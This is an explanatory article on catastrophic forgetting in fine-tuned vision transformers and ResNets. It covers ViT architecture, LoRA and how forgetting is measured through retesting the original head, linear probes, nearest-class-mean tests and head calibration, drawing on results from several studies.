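# Catastrophic forgetting in fine-tuned vision transformers: how it is measured and why it matters for language and multimodal models

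## Fine-tuning, vision transformers and forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is the tendency of a neural network to rapidly and drastically lose what it learned earlier when it trains on something new. Today the problem arises most often in fine-tuning. Most people who need an image classifier start with a model that someone else trained on a very large collection of images (pretraining) and train it a little further on a much smaller collection of their own (fine-tuning). The resulting model usually classifies the new images well, but it is often worse than before at classifying the original ones.

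Researchers measure forgetting by testing a model before and after fine-tuning. The source task is what the model could do before fine-tuning, most often sorting photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet-1K dataset. The target task is the new one. Forgetting is the drop in source-task accuracy after fine-tuning, and retention is the accuracy that remains. If accuracy falls from 80% to 55%, forgetting is 25 percentage points and retention is 55%.

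### How a vision transformer classifies an image

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the transformer, a network design built for text, to images with as few changes as possible. The model cuts the image into square patches and treats each patch as a language model treats a word. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into patches of 16 by 16, yields 14 × 14 = 196 patches. Each patch holds 768 numbers (16 × 16 pixels × 3 colours), which a learned linear map turns into a vector called a token. The model adds a learned position vector to each token, because the later layers would otherwise have no information about where each patch was in the image. It also puts an extra token, the class token, at the front to collect information from all the patches.

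The 197 tokens then pass through a stack of blocks, twelve in the "Base" size that most of the forgetting studies use. Each block has two parts. The first, self-attention, computes three vectors from each token: a query, a key and a value. For each token, it compares the query with the keys of all the tokens, converts the resulting scores into weights that sum to one, and uses them to average the tokens' values. The token for a patch of fur can therefore include information from a patch showing an ear. The second part is a small two-layer network that transforms each token separately. Each part adds its output to its input.

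After the last block, the class token is a list of 768 numbers, which are the image's features. Everything that produces them is the backbone, about 86 million weights in the Base model. The head, which comes last, is in its simplest form a single linear layer with one row of 768 weights and a constant for each class. Multiplying a row by the features and adding the constant gives that class a raw score, or logit. A standard formula, the softmax, converts the logits into probabilities, and the model predicts the class with the highest probability. A linear head for 1,000 classes has 769,000 weights, under 1% of the model.

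Although the head is a small part of the model, it affects how forgetting is measured. For fine-tuning, Dosovitskiy and colleagues replace the pretrained head with a new one, initialised to zero, with one row for each class in the target task. The fine-tuned model therefore has no output for the ImageNet categories. Measuring how well it still recognises them requires attaching either the old head or a new one fitted to the altered features, and the two can give different results.

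### Three kinds of pretraining

In supervised pretraining, people supply the labels. ImageNet-1K has about 1.3 million labelled images, and the larger ImageNet-21k has 14 million in some 21,000 classes. The source task is explicit here, and the model comes with a head that performs it.

Self-supervised pretraining does without labels. Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, introduced the method DINO, which trains one network, the student, to match the output of another, the teacher. From each image the procedure takes two large crops and several small ones. The teacher receives only the large crops and the student receives all of them, and training adjusts the student so that its output for one crop agrees with the teacher's output for a different crop of the same picture. The teacher has no training of its own. Its weights are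 a slowly moving average of the student's:

teacher ← λ · teacher + (1 − λ) · student, with λ rising from 0.996 to 1.

The student and teacher networks could agree by giving the same output for every image, so Caron and colleagues prevent this by centring and sharpening the teacher's outputs. DINOv2, a later version of their method, also hides some patches from the student and trains it to match the teacher's features at those positions, as *Two Global Crops Suffice* (2026) describes.

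A DINO backbone has no class head, so Caron and colleagues measured its ImageNet accuracy in two ways. A linear classifier trained on the features of the Base model with 16-pixel patches scored 78.2%. A k-nearest-neighbour classifier, in which the 20 labelled training images with the closest features vote on each test image, scored 76.1%. In later studies, the "source accuracy" of such a model is a score of this kind, on a task the model was not pretrained to do.

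The third kind learns from captions. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million image-text pairs from the internet and trained a model called CLIP, which has one encoder for images and one for text. Given a batch of N pairs, training raises the similarity of the N true pairings and lowers that of the N² − N false ones. Their batch size of 32,768 gives over a billion comparisons per step. To classify an image, CLIP encodes the names of the candidate classes and picks the name whose encoding is closest to the image's. The text encoder therefore replaces the classification head, and changing the list of names changes the classifier. CLIP matched the ImageNet accuracy of the original ResNet-50, an older network, without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training examples. Because CLIP's source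 task has no fixed list of categories, no single test measures what it could do before fine-tuning.

All three kinds have since grown considerably. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained DINOv3, a self-supervised model with 7 billion weights, and they note that SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder, two successors of CLIP, learned from more than 40 billion image-text pairs. They designed DINOv3 to be used with its backbone unchanged, and report that it beat specialised fine-tuned systems this way at detecting objects and dividing images into regions. Where an unchanged backbone works this well, keeping it unchanged is the simplest way to prevent forgetting.

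### Full fine-tuning, head-only training and LoRA

Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Training starts from the pretrained values and uses gradient descent to reduce the error on target images. This error does not measure performance on the source task.

Head-only training, the opposite choice, freezes the backbone and trains only the new head, which for 100 classes means 76,900 weights. The features of every image stay the same, so the old head, if someone kept it, still works as before. Jiang, Shu and colleagues (2022) report in *Transferability in Deep Learning*, a survey of pretraining and adaptation, that fine-tuning the whole network is more accurate on the new task. Many papers call head-only training "linear probing", but the same phrase also names a measurement, in which a researcher fits a new linear classifier to a model's features to see what they still distinguish. The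 term is best kept for the measurement.

Between the two lies LoRA, or low-rank adaptation. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, devised it for language models so large that storing a separate full copy for each task had become impractical. It freezes each original weight matrix W and adds a trainable correction:

W' = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns and A has r rows and k columns, where the rank r is a small number that the user picks. B starts at zero, so at the first step the model behaves exactly as it did before. (Hu and colleagues also scale BA by a constant, left out here.)

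The query matrix in a Base vision transformer is 768 by 768 and has 589,824 entries. At rank 8, B has 768 × 8 = 6,144 entries and A has 8 × 768 = 6,144, for a total of 12,288, or about 2% of the original. *Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning of Self-supervised ViTs without Catastrophic Forgetting* (Akbarian Bafghi, Harilal and colleagues, 2024) applies these corrections to the query and value matrices. Across twelve blocks, the 24 corrections have 294,912 trainable parameters, compared with about 86 million in full fine-tuning.

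LoRA can cause forgetting even though it keeps the old weights. A user can subtract BA to recover the original model, as Hu and colleagues point out, but while BA is in place it acts on every image, including images from the source task. Rank 8 confines the change in a layer's output to eight directions out of 768, but it doesn't limit how far the output can move along them. How much forgetting LoRA causes therefore has to be measured experimentally.

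### Where the idea of catastrophic forgetting comes from

The term comes from psychologists who were asking whether neural networks could model human memory. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes an experiment that Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen published in 1989. They trained a small network on the 17 single-digit sums that involve a one (1 + 1 to 9 + 1, and 1 + 2 to 1 + 9) until it answered all of them correctly. Then they trained it on the 17 sums that involve a two. Within one to five passes through the twos, accuracy on the ones had dropped from 100% to 20%. Five passes later it was 1%, and by the fifteenth pass the network answered none of the old sums correctly. People who learn a second list of word pairs also forget some of the first, but gradually, and this contrast led McCloskey and Cohen to use the word "catastrophic".

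Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid loss in networks that studied items one after another. He tried several variants, including one that started with some learned memory, but none solved the problem.

The result surprised researchers, though they had expected some interference. A network stores everything in one shared set of weights, and adjusting them for a new task is likely to move them away from the values that suited the old one. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024), in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, recall that Hinton and colleagues guessed in 1986 that the many small adjustments would mostly cancel out in their effect on earlier tasks, but they do not. The harm comes from the order of training rather than from a lack of capacity, since the same network learns both tasks if their examples are mixed together.

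Freezing all the weights would prevent forgetting, but it would also prevent the model from learning anything new. Researchers call this trade-off the stability–plasticity dilemma, and van de Ven and colleagues observe that methods which reduce forgetting often impair new learning. Head-only training is close to the stable end of this trade-off, and full fine-tuning is at the plastic end.

Two further findings from French's review are relevant to modern models. Hetherington and Seidenberg measured how long a network took to relearn old material, and found that one which seemed to have lost everything could often recover it very quickly. Later work showed that not all forgetting is so easily reversed, but a failed test still doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. McRae and Hetherington reported that pretraining on a random sample eliminated catastrophic interference in domains with a lot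 of internal regularity. Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues did not see this protection in a DINO vision transformer pretrained on more than a million photographs, which lost most of its ImageNet accuracy after ten steps of full fine-tuning on another dataset.

### How fine-tuning differs from continual learning

Most research on forgetting belongs to a field called continual learning, which studies networks that learn from a changing stream of data. In the usual experiment, researchers split one dataset into a sequence of similar tasks. Split MNIST, for example, divides the ten handwritten digits into five tasks of two digits each. The researchers have all the data and can retest the network on every earlier task at any time.

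Fine-tuning is more lopsided, with one enormous source task and typically one small target task. The person doing the fine-tuning often has the pretrained model but not its pretraining data, a situation that *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting* (2025) calls "data-oblivious". They then can't use the obvious remedy of mixing old examples in with the new, and need substitutes for the old data. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) argues for using open text collections and public benchmarks in place of a language model's proprietary pretraining data, while *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) uses text generated by the original model. These substitutes can protect or test only the abilities they cover.

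*Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning* (2026) points out that a new training stage can change more than the data, so forgetting measured from one stage to the next can reflect several causes. For example, fine-tuning a DINO model on labelled car images changes both the data and the training objective.

Jiang and colleagues define the aim of adaptation as low error on the target task, and they discuss forgetting mainly because it can make a model overfit its few target examples. This aim is sensible for someone who only needs to tell cars apart, but a user who follows it has no reason to run the source test and may not notice what the model has forgotten.

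The datasets below recur in the vision studies. ImageNet-1K is nearly always the source, and the others are targets. The image counts come from Radford and colleagues.

| Dataset | What the images show | Classes | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | Objects, animals and scenes | 1,000 | 1,281,167 | 50,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny pictures of animals and vehicles | 10 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
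| CIFAR-100 | Tiny pictures of everyday things | 100 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| Stanford Cars | Car models | 196 | 8,144 | 8,041 |
| FGVC Aircraft | Aircraft variants | 100 | 6,667 | 3,333 |
| Oxford Flowers 102 | Flower species | 102 | 2,040 | 6,149 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pets | Cat and dog breeds | 37 | 3,680 | 3,669 |
| Food-101 | Dishes | 101 | 75,750 | 25,250 |
| Describable Textures | Surfaces, such as striped or woven | 47 | 3,760 | 1,880 |
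| EuroSAT | Land use seen from a satellite | 10 | 10,000 | 5,000 |

Stanford Cars has one training image for every 157 in ImageNet-1K, and all of them show cars. Fine-tuning on a few thousand such images can erase much of what a model learned from more than a million. One question is how much the model loses, and how far that depends on the target task and the fine-tuning method. Another is what it loses. The features may no longer separate the old categories, or they may still separate them but no longer fit the old classification head. These two problems have different remedies.

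Forgetting also matters for language models. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Fine-tuning such a model on a company's own documents can weaken this behavior, just as fine-tuning a vision transformer can weaken its ability to recognize ImageNet categories. A test on the company's documents would not reveal the change.

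## Retesting the source task with the original classifier

The most direct way to measure forgetting is to keep the original classification head and reuse it after fine-tuning. A researcher records the pretrained model's accuracy on the 50,000 ImageNet test images, saves its head, and fine-tunes the model with a new head for the target classes. The researcher then reattaches the original head to the fine-tuned backbone and tests it on the same images. Because the head is identical in both tests, any difference in accuracy comes from the backbone.

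For a DINO model, a classifier fitted to the original features serves as the old head.

Retesting is more complicated for convolutional networks, which slide small learned filters over an image instead of comparing patches with one another. ResNets, the most common family, contain batch-normalisation layers that rescale the network's internal values using averages collected from the training images. After fine-tuning on cars, those averages describe car images, so *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting* restored the original batch-normalisation layers along with the original head before retesting its ResNets. A standard vision transformer normalises each token separately and stores no such averages.

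### Points, percentages and averages

A single retest gives forgetting in points. Dividing that by the starting accuracy gives the relative loss:

relative forgetting = forgetting / accuracy before

In *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting*, a ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy fell from 79.02% to 36.91%, averaged over six target datasets, a loss of 42.11 points, or 53% of its original accuracy. The smaller ResNet-18 fell from 69.76% to 19.58%, a loss of 50.18 points, or 72%. ResNet-18 lost more by both measures, but the two don't always give the same ranking. A model that drops from 80% to 50% loses more points than one that drops from 50% to 25% (30 against 25), but a smaller share of its accuracy (37.5% against 50%). A phrase like "lost 70% accuracy" is ambiguous because it could refer to either measure. A model that started at 78% could be left with 8% or 23%.

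When a model learns several tasks in turn, each of them except the last has had a chance to be forgotten. Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues (2022), in *Architecture Matters in Continual Learning*, average the losses over T tasks:

average forgetting = 1/(T − 1) × Σ (best earlier accuracy on task i − final accuracy on task i), for i = 1 to T − 1

Take an invented model that starts with ImageNet and then learns Cars and Flowers:

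| Tested after | ImageNet | Cars | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 80% | – | – |
| Learning Cars | 70% | 84% | – |
| Learning Flowers | 64% | 72% | 90% |

The model has lost 16 points on ImageNet and 12 on Cars, so its average forgetting is 14 points. Its final average accuracy over all three tasks is 75.3%.

Average forgetting gives the 1,000 ImageNet classes the same weight as 196 kinds of car, so it doesn't measure lost ImageNet accuracy alone. It also favors models that learn little, because a model can't lose much accuracy on a task it never learned well. *Improving Vision Transformers for Incremental Learning* (2021) points out that a frozen model gets a perfect score of zero. Average forgetting therefore needs to be reported with average accuracy.

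### Learning four datasets in a row

Soutif-Cormerais, Magistri and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Analysis of Forgetting in Pre-trained Models with Incremental Low-Rank Updates*, trained a vision transformer (ViT-Base with 16-pixel patches) and a convolutional network (ResNet-50) on Stanford Cars, Oxford Flowers, FGVC Aircraft and a set of 200 bird species, in that order. Both models were pretrained on ImageNet-1K and started with similar accuracy, 79.14% for the transformer and 80.04% for the ResNet.

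For each task, the researchers trained a LoRA correction, added it permanently to the weights and started a new one for the next task. They corrected the query, key and value matrices in the transformer and the last convolution of each block in the ResNet, so that about a quarter of the weights could change in both networks. They scaled the corrections in proportion to the rank, because otherwise a higher rank would have lowered the effective learning rate. Each task kept its own head, which the researchers used when testing on that task's dataset. For comparison, in separate runs, they trained only the heads or trained the same matrices directly, with no limit on rank.

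The table gives average forgetting in points, with final average accuracy in brackets, over four runs. They did not try ranks above 7 on the ResNet.

| What they trained | Vision transformer | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Head only | 0 (62.4%) | 0 (60.0%) |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 8.4 (70.7%) | 25.0 (51.6%) |
| LoRA, rank 2 | 9.7 (70.2%) | 24.7 (51.7%) |
| LoRA, rank 4 | 12.6 (68.3%) | 26.5 (50.8%) |
| LoRA, rank 6 | 14.2 (67.3%) | 26.0 (51.5%) |
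| LoRA, rank 8 | 16.2 (65.9%) | – |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 20.8 (62.1%) | – |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 27.9 (56.3%) | – |
| Same matrices, no rank limit | 63.3 (12.7%) | 44.6 (41.8%) |

In the transformer, forgetting grew steadily with rank. At higher ranks, it learned each new task somewhat better, but the extra forgetting outweighed the gain, and from rank 16 upward it did no better overall than with head-only training. The ResNet forgot about 25 points at every rank tested, and head-only training gave it the best final average.

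Without a rank limit, the transformer lost an average of 63.3 points, nearly all of its accuracy on the four earlier tasks. Its best accuracies had been 79.1% on ImageNet, 83.0% on Cars, 86.1% on Flowers and 30.0% on Aircraft. These average 69.6%, so the average accuracy after forgetting was only about 6%.

Task order somewhat changed the amount of forgetting. In the order Aircraft, Birds, Flowers, Cars, the transformer's forgetting rose from 6.5 points at rank 1 to 22.3 at rank 32, while the ResNet's stayed between 19.9 and 22.1. Adding Learning without Forgetting, a method that needs no source data, greatly reduced forgetting at every rank.

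### Do transformers forget more than convolutional networks?

Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues write that forgetting is "particularly magnified" in vision transformers, but they tested no convolutional network. *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning* (2026) makes the milder claim that transformers forget more in some cases, citing *Improving Vision Transformers for Incremental Learning*. In that paper, a plain vision transformer did worse than a comparable ResNet at learning classes in stages. The researchers thought this was mainly because transformers need much longer training. But after they gave the transformer a convolutional first stage and corrected its bias towards new classes, it forgot less than the ResNet.

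In the results of Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues, which architecture forgets more depends on the method, so they support neither side in general. The ResNet forgot three times as much as the transformer with a rank-1 correction, but the transformer forgot 19 points more than the ResNet with no rank limit. The order reverses somewhere around rank 32, where the transformer forgot 27.9 points, about as much as the ResNet did at rank 7 (26.7 points).

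Even the 63.3 figure depends on the training settings. The learning rate sets the size of each training step, and Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues kept it at 0.001 throughout. In *Least but not Last*, Quercia, Bangun and colleagues (2026) used a rate fifty times lower, 0.00002, to train an ImageNet vision transformer of the same size on eleven datasets separately. ImageNet accuracy fell by an average of 7.05 points with full fine-tuning and 8.79 with LoRA at rank 32. After training on Stanford Cars, the losses were 8.82 and 12.13. The two experiments are not directly comparable, because Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues measured losses over a sequence of tasks, while Quercia and colleagues measured ImageNet losses after a single task. But in the Quercia experiment the loss was small even when every weight could change for up to 200 passes through the data. Quercia and colleagues also found slightly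 more forgetting with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, the reverse of what Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues found in both networks. A large loss under full fine-tuning may therefore reflect the learning rate as much as the transformer.

Among networks trained from scratch, forgetting can vary widely within one family. Mirzadeh and colleagues split CIFAR-100 into 20 tasks and trained several networks on them in sequence. ResNet-18 forgot 36.8 points and ResNet-50 only 9.5, while two small vision transformers forgot 21.9 and 12.2. The researchers attributed the difference between the ResNets to width, as ResNet-50's layers are four times as wide. On ImageNet, split into ten tasks of 100 classes, the Base vision transformer forgot 15.9 points, ResNet-50 19.0 and a plain six-layer convolutional network 3.9. The plain network forgot less partly because it had learned less. It scored 70.1% on each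 task just after learning it, compared with 83.3% for ResNet-50, and their final scores were almost equal, at 66.7% and 66.1%.

Later work is consistent with these findings. *PatchAdaNet* (2026) tests one method for learning new classes with a convolutional and a transformer backbone, and records the largest drop on any single earlier task. On CIFAR-10, the convolutional version had lost about 81 points after the second task and the transformer about 24. On miniImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, neither had a lasting advantage. *Effect of scale on catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* reports that large pretrained ResNets and transformers both resist forgetting much better than networks trained from scratch, and that this resistance grows with model size and the amount of pretraining data.

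The evidence does not support a general ranking of the two families. Anyone comparing two pretrained models for a particular job would do better to retest both with the fine-tuning method and learning rate they intend to use.

### Which ImageNet classes the model loses

Overall accuracy can hide a large loss in one class. ImageNet has 50 test images per class, so a model could get every sports car wrong and lose only 0.1 percentage points overall.

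Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues looked for such concentrations by listing the new errors on ImageNet after fine-tuning on one dataset. The transformer, fine-tuned with a rank-32 correction, lost 7 points of ImageNet accuracy after learning Cars, and the class it forgot most was "sports car". Grilles, tow trucks, convertibles, minivans, limousines and pickups were also among the twenty worst. After Aircraft, the most forgotten class was "airliner". They then scored every class name by its closeness to the word "car" or "plane" in a hierarchy of word meanings, and found that the forgotten classes were closer than ImageNet classes in general. They call this contextual forgetting.

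They found no such pattern in the ResNet-50. After fine-tuning on Cars, its new errors were spread almost randomly across ImageNet. This contrast is weaker evidence than the transformer result because the two networks had lost very different amounts of accuracy. Even at rank 1, which the researchers chose to give the pattern its best chance of appearing, the ResNet's ImageNet accuracy had dropped 20 points to 60%. A loss that large could hide a smaller, class-specific effect.

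A car dealer's fine-tuned transformer is most likely to have lost the ImageNet classes related to cars, so those are the classes to check first. Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues suggest that someone who still has source images could mix in more images from the related classes during fine-tuning.

### How earlier fine-tuning affects later learning

A user who never needs the ImageNet classes again may still pay for losing them. Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues compared a transformer that learned the four datasets in sequence, with no rank limit, against fresh copies of the pretrained model that each learned one dataset directly. The accuracies are those measured just after each dataset was learned:

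| Dataset | Learned in sequence | Learned directly | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 83.0% | 83.0% | 0 |
| Flowers | 86.1% | 90.3% | −4.2 |
| Aircraft | 30.0% | 58.6% | −28.6 |
| Birds | 36.8% | 73.7% | −36.9 |

After fine-tuning on Cars and Flowers, the model reached barely half the accuracy on Aircraft that the original would have reached. The researchers conclude that the first two rounds had destroyed much of the pretrained knowledge that is useful for recognising aircraft. The experiment can't rule out that the weights had instead moved to a region from which further training is harder, but the user loses the same accuracy either way. It is safer to start each new task from the original pretrained model, which requires keeping a copy of it.

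Sequential training can also help. In another experiment, the researchers split each dataset in two and trained through the sequence twice with LoRA, using a different half each time. The transformer reached about 45% on the first half of Aircraft and about 52% on the second half, several tasks later. The ResNet went from about 30% to 45%. So the networks retained some of what they had learned from the first half through the tasks in between.

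### Training examples that a model forgets and relearns

In research on fine-tuning, "forgetting" can also mean that, during training, a model classifies an image correctly after one pass through the data (an epoch) and wrongly after the next. This meaning doesn't involve a source task. Toneva and colleagues called such a change a forgetting event. They counted these events in networks trained from scratch on CIFAR images and found many images that the networks never forgot after learning them.

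Daga and Ramu (2026), in *Not All Forgetting Is Equal*, counted forgetting events during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned two models pretrained on ImageNet, a ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer called DeiT-Small, on retinal scans and on photographs of 200 bird species. They trained only the head for the first five epochs, then all the weights, and tested each model on its whole training set after every epoch. They never retested the models on ImageNet, so their results concern how steadily a model learns the new task.

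Once DeiT-Small had learned its training images, it never forgot roughly 76% of them on either dataset, compared with roughly 55% for ResNet-18. ResNet-18 trained for longer and so had more chances to forget, but the gap remained when the researchers cut all runs to the same length. Most forgetting was brief. Among images that a model forgot at least once, the chance of losing a correct answer from one epoch to the next was 2% to 5%, and the chance of regaining a lost one was 47% to 70%. Fine-tuning offers no similar chance to recover lost ImageNet accuracy, because the fine-tuning data contain no ImageNet images.

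Much of the pattern of forgetting comes from the images themselves. When Daga and Ramu ranked images by how quickly a model forgot them, the rankings from two runs of the same network correlated at 0.37 to 0.59. Rankings from a run of ResNet-18 and a run of DeiT-Small agreed less, correlating at 0.30 on the retinal scans and 0.19 on the birds. The first version of the study, from April 2026, reported almost no agreement between runs because a programming error matched images by their position in each run's training list, and the lists differed. The agreement appeared once the researchers matched images by file name. Showing the model the quickly forgotten images up to 28 times as often gave no reliable gain in accuracy over drawing images at random.

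Counting forgetting events does not measure the loss of ImageNet accuracy, so DeiT-Small's steadier learning is not evidence that transformers retain their source task better.

### When the old head no longer fits the features

An old head can fail on features that are still informative. Suppose a backbone produces two features, and the old head predicts "cat" when the first is high and "dog" when the second is high. If fine-tuning swaps the two features, the old head will mislabel every cat and dog, so its accuracy will be zero even though the features separate cats from dogs as well as before.

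Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues suspect that something similar explains why the network forgot sports cars. Training on 196 kinds of car changes the features of car images more than those of other images, and the ImageNet head never adapts to the change. The network might even have become better at telling cars apart while its score on ImageNet's car classes fell.

*Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) distinguishes this kind of misalignment from fading, in which the feature becomes weaker. In a small experiment with a vision transformer that learned CIFAR-10 in stages, the researchers saw signs of both and judged fading to be the main cause of forgetting. Either one lowers the old head's accuracy, so retesting doesn't show which one caused the drop.

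Whether the features are intact matters to anyone deciding how to repair the model. If they are, a new ImageNet head will restore the lost accuracy, and the backbone can stay as it is. A linear probe, which fits a new classifier to the fine-tuned backbone's features, can test this. A company that wants to run one backbone with two heads, the old one for general objects and a new one for cars, doesn't need to know, because the retest already measures the accuracy it will get from the old head.

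## Testing whether the features or only the classifier were damaged

Three simple classifiers can test a backbone's features without the old head. Researchers freeze the backbone and fit each classifier to the features of labelled source images, so any correct predictions must come from those features.

### Nearest neighbours, class means and linear probes

In the k-nearest-neighbour test, which Caron and colleagues used on DINO, the labelled images with the closest features vote on each test image's label. This requires no training, but the set of stored features can be large. For a Base vision transformer and the whole ImageNet training set, it contains 1,281,167 × 768 numbers, or about 984 million. *Transfer without Forgetting* (Boschini, Bonicelli and colleagues, 2022) reports this test on a ResNet-18 that was pretrained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and then trained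 on CIFAR-100 in stages. The network's k-nearest-neighbour accuracy on Tiny ImageNet fell steadily from stage to stage.

In the nearest-class-mean test, the researcher averages the features of each class's labelled images and assigns each test image to the class with the closest average. Only the averages need to be stored, which takes 768,000 numbers for ImageNet. A handful of images per class can give a usable average.

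For a linear probe, *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation* (2026) sets out the usual procedure:

1. Create a new linear head with one row of weights for each source class.
2. Pass every source training image through the frozen backbone once and save the features.
3. Train the head on the saved features.
4. Measure its accuracy on the source test images.

Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, turned the probe into a measure of forgetting by fitting one before and another after the new training:

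representation forgetting = probe accuracy before − probe accuracy after

They applied the probe to a ResNet-18 that learned ImageNet, then indoor scenes, birds and flowers. Accuracy with the old ImageNet head fell heavily, but probe accuracy fell much less. Measured by probe accuracy, plain fine-tuning came close to some methods designed to prevent forgetting. Wider and deeper networks also forgot less by this measure, a pattern harder to see with the old heads.

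### How the tests can mislead

All three tests use labelled source images that the deployed model will never receive. A probe trained on a million ImageNet photographs measures what someone could recover with that data. Even if the probe does well, the deployed model may still get every answer wrong with its existing head.

A probe can score well above chance even on a class that the network never saw in training. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), a study of methods for removing a class from a trained model, includes a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with one class left out. The network's own output scored 0% on that class, but a linear probe on its features scored 45.14%, compared with about 10% for guessing among ten classes. The probe could learn the missing class from features the network had learned for the other nine.

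Probe accuracy after fine-tuning is therefore hard to interpret on its own. Suppose a probe scores 75% before fine-tuning and 60% after it, while the same probe scores 45% on a backbone that never learned the source task. Training on the source task added 30 points, and fine-tuning removed half of them. A reader who saw only the 60% might conclude that most of the knowledge had survived.

*Preserving Linear Separability in Continual Learning by Backward Feature Projection* (2023) repeats its probes with different shares of the training data, which gives an idea of how much labelled data the recovery takes.

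The tests can also underestimate how much information the features retain. Nearest neighbours and class means depend on distances, and every feature contributes to a distance. If fine-tuning on cars makes the features vary strongly with paint colour, two dogs of the same breed may end up far apart because their coats differ. A linear probe can give those features a weight near zero, but it misses any information that only a curved boundary could use. Class means also work poorly when a class forms two clusters, such as open and closed umbrellas, because the average falls between them. A low score on one test is therefore weak evidence of loss unless another test also gives a low score.

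### Fine-tuning on only some of the classes

*Holistic Transfer* (Tu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studied the case where users need a model to recognise all its classes but have new images of only some. For example, a wildlife camera in a new place may photograph only a few species in its first months, but its model must still recognise the others when they appear.

One of Tu and colleagues' datasets, Office-Home, has 65 kinds of everyday object in four styles: art, clip art, product pictures and real-world photographs. They trained a ResNet-50 on all 65 classes in one style, then fine-tuned it on 30 of them in another. Averaged over six pairs of styles, accuracy on the 35 classes absent from fine-tuning fell from 65.7% to 22.4%, and overall accuracy fell from 63.9% to 53.5%. They described this as catastrophic forgetting. They also found that the features had collapsed into fewer dimensions,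 and suspected that this hurt the absent classes.

Several of the same researchers then took a closer look. Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated*, fine-tuned models on roughly half of their classes in three benchmarks and tested them on all the classes:

- ImageNet-R and ImageNet-S contain artistic renditions of 200 ImageNet classes and sketches of all 1,000. The model was a ResNet-50 pretrained on ordinary ImageNet photographs.
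- VTAB is a collection of varied image tasks, of which they used eight. The model was CLIP's image encoder, a vision transformer with 32-pixel patches (ViT-B/32), with a head built from the encoded class names.
- Office-Home used the same ResNet-50 set-up as before.

Accuracy on the absent classes was measured both with the model's ordinary head and by assigning each image to the class whose mean feature vector was nearest. The table gives benchmark averages before and after fine-tuning.

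| Benchmark | Ordinary head | Nearest class mean |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R and ImageNet-S | 23.8% → 3.5% | 32.5% → 50.5% |
| VTAB, eight datasets | 57.4% → 39.1% | 77.2% → 80.5% |
| Office-Home | 65.5% → 22.4% | 73.7% → 75.8% |

Accuracy on the absent classes fell by roughly 15 to 40 points with the ordinary head, but rose when class means were used instead. Fine-tuning had made the features more useful for recognising classes it never included, most of all on the renditions and sketches. This is compatible with the collapse that Tu and colleagues saw, since features can vary in fewer directions and still keep the classes apart.

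Mai and colleagues took the class means from held-out images in the new style, including images of the absent classes. A user would have no new-style images of those classes, so the test is useful for diagnosis but does not produce a classifier the user could build.

### Finding the fault in the head

If the features improved, the head must be producing the errors. Mai and colleagues narrowed the fault down by changing the labels that the model could choose from. They define

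Acc(A/B) = the share of test images from class set A that the model labels correctly when it may choose only among the classes in set B

Acc(absent/all) is the ordinary accuracy on the absent classes. Acc(absent/absent) uses the same images but excludes the fine-tuned classes from the possible predictions. If the first score falls and the second holds steady, the model can still distinguish the absent classes from one another but misclassifies their images as fine-tuned classes.

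The probabilities split the same way. For an absent class such as "kettle":

P(kettle) = P(some absent class) × P(kettle, given that it is an absent class)

Take an invented model with four classes, fine-tuned on chairs and lamps only. The table shows its logits for two pictures.

| Picture and model | Chair | Lamp | Clock (absent) | Kettle (absent) | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle, before fine-tuning | 3 | 2 | 4 | 6 | Kettle |
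| Kettle, after fine-tuning | 7 | 5 | 1 | 4 | Chair |
| Kettle, with 4 added to absent classes | 7 | 5 | 5 | 8 | Kettle |
| Chair, after fine-tuning | 12 | 5 | 2 | 3 | Chair |
| Chair, with 4 added to absent classes | 12 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Chair |

After fine-tuning, the model classifies the kettle picture as a chair. It assigns only 4% probability to the two absent classes together, but kettle accounts for 95% of that. Adding 4 to both absent logits raises their combined probability to 72% without changing kettle's share, so the model classifies the kettle correctly again and still classifies the chair correctly. Any constant between 3 and 9 gives the right label for both pictures, but a larger one would cause the model to classify the chair as a kettle.

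The real models behaved much like this one. In their appendix, Mai and colleagues repeat the ImageNet experiments with a ViT-B/32 pretrained on ImageNet, so it can be compared with the ResNet-50. The scores below are for absent classes, before and after fine-tuning.

| Model and dataset | Acc(absent/all) | Acc(absent/absent) | Nearest class mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-R | 24.2% → 1.7% | 24.6% → 37.9% | 32.7% → 51.6% |
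| ViT-B/32, ImageNet-R | 24.4% → 12.2% | 24.9% → 43.2% | 37.9% → 51.4% |
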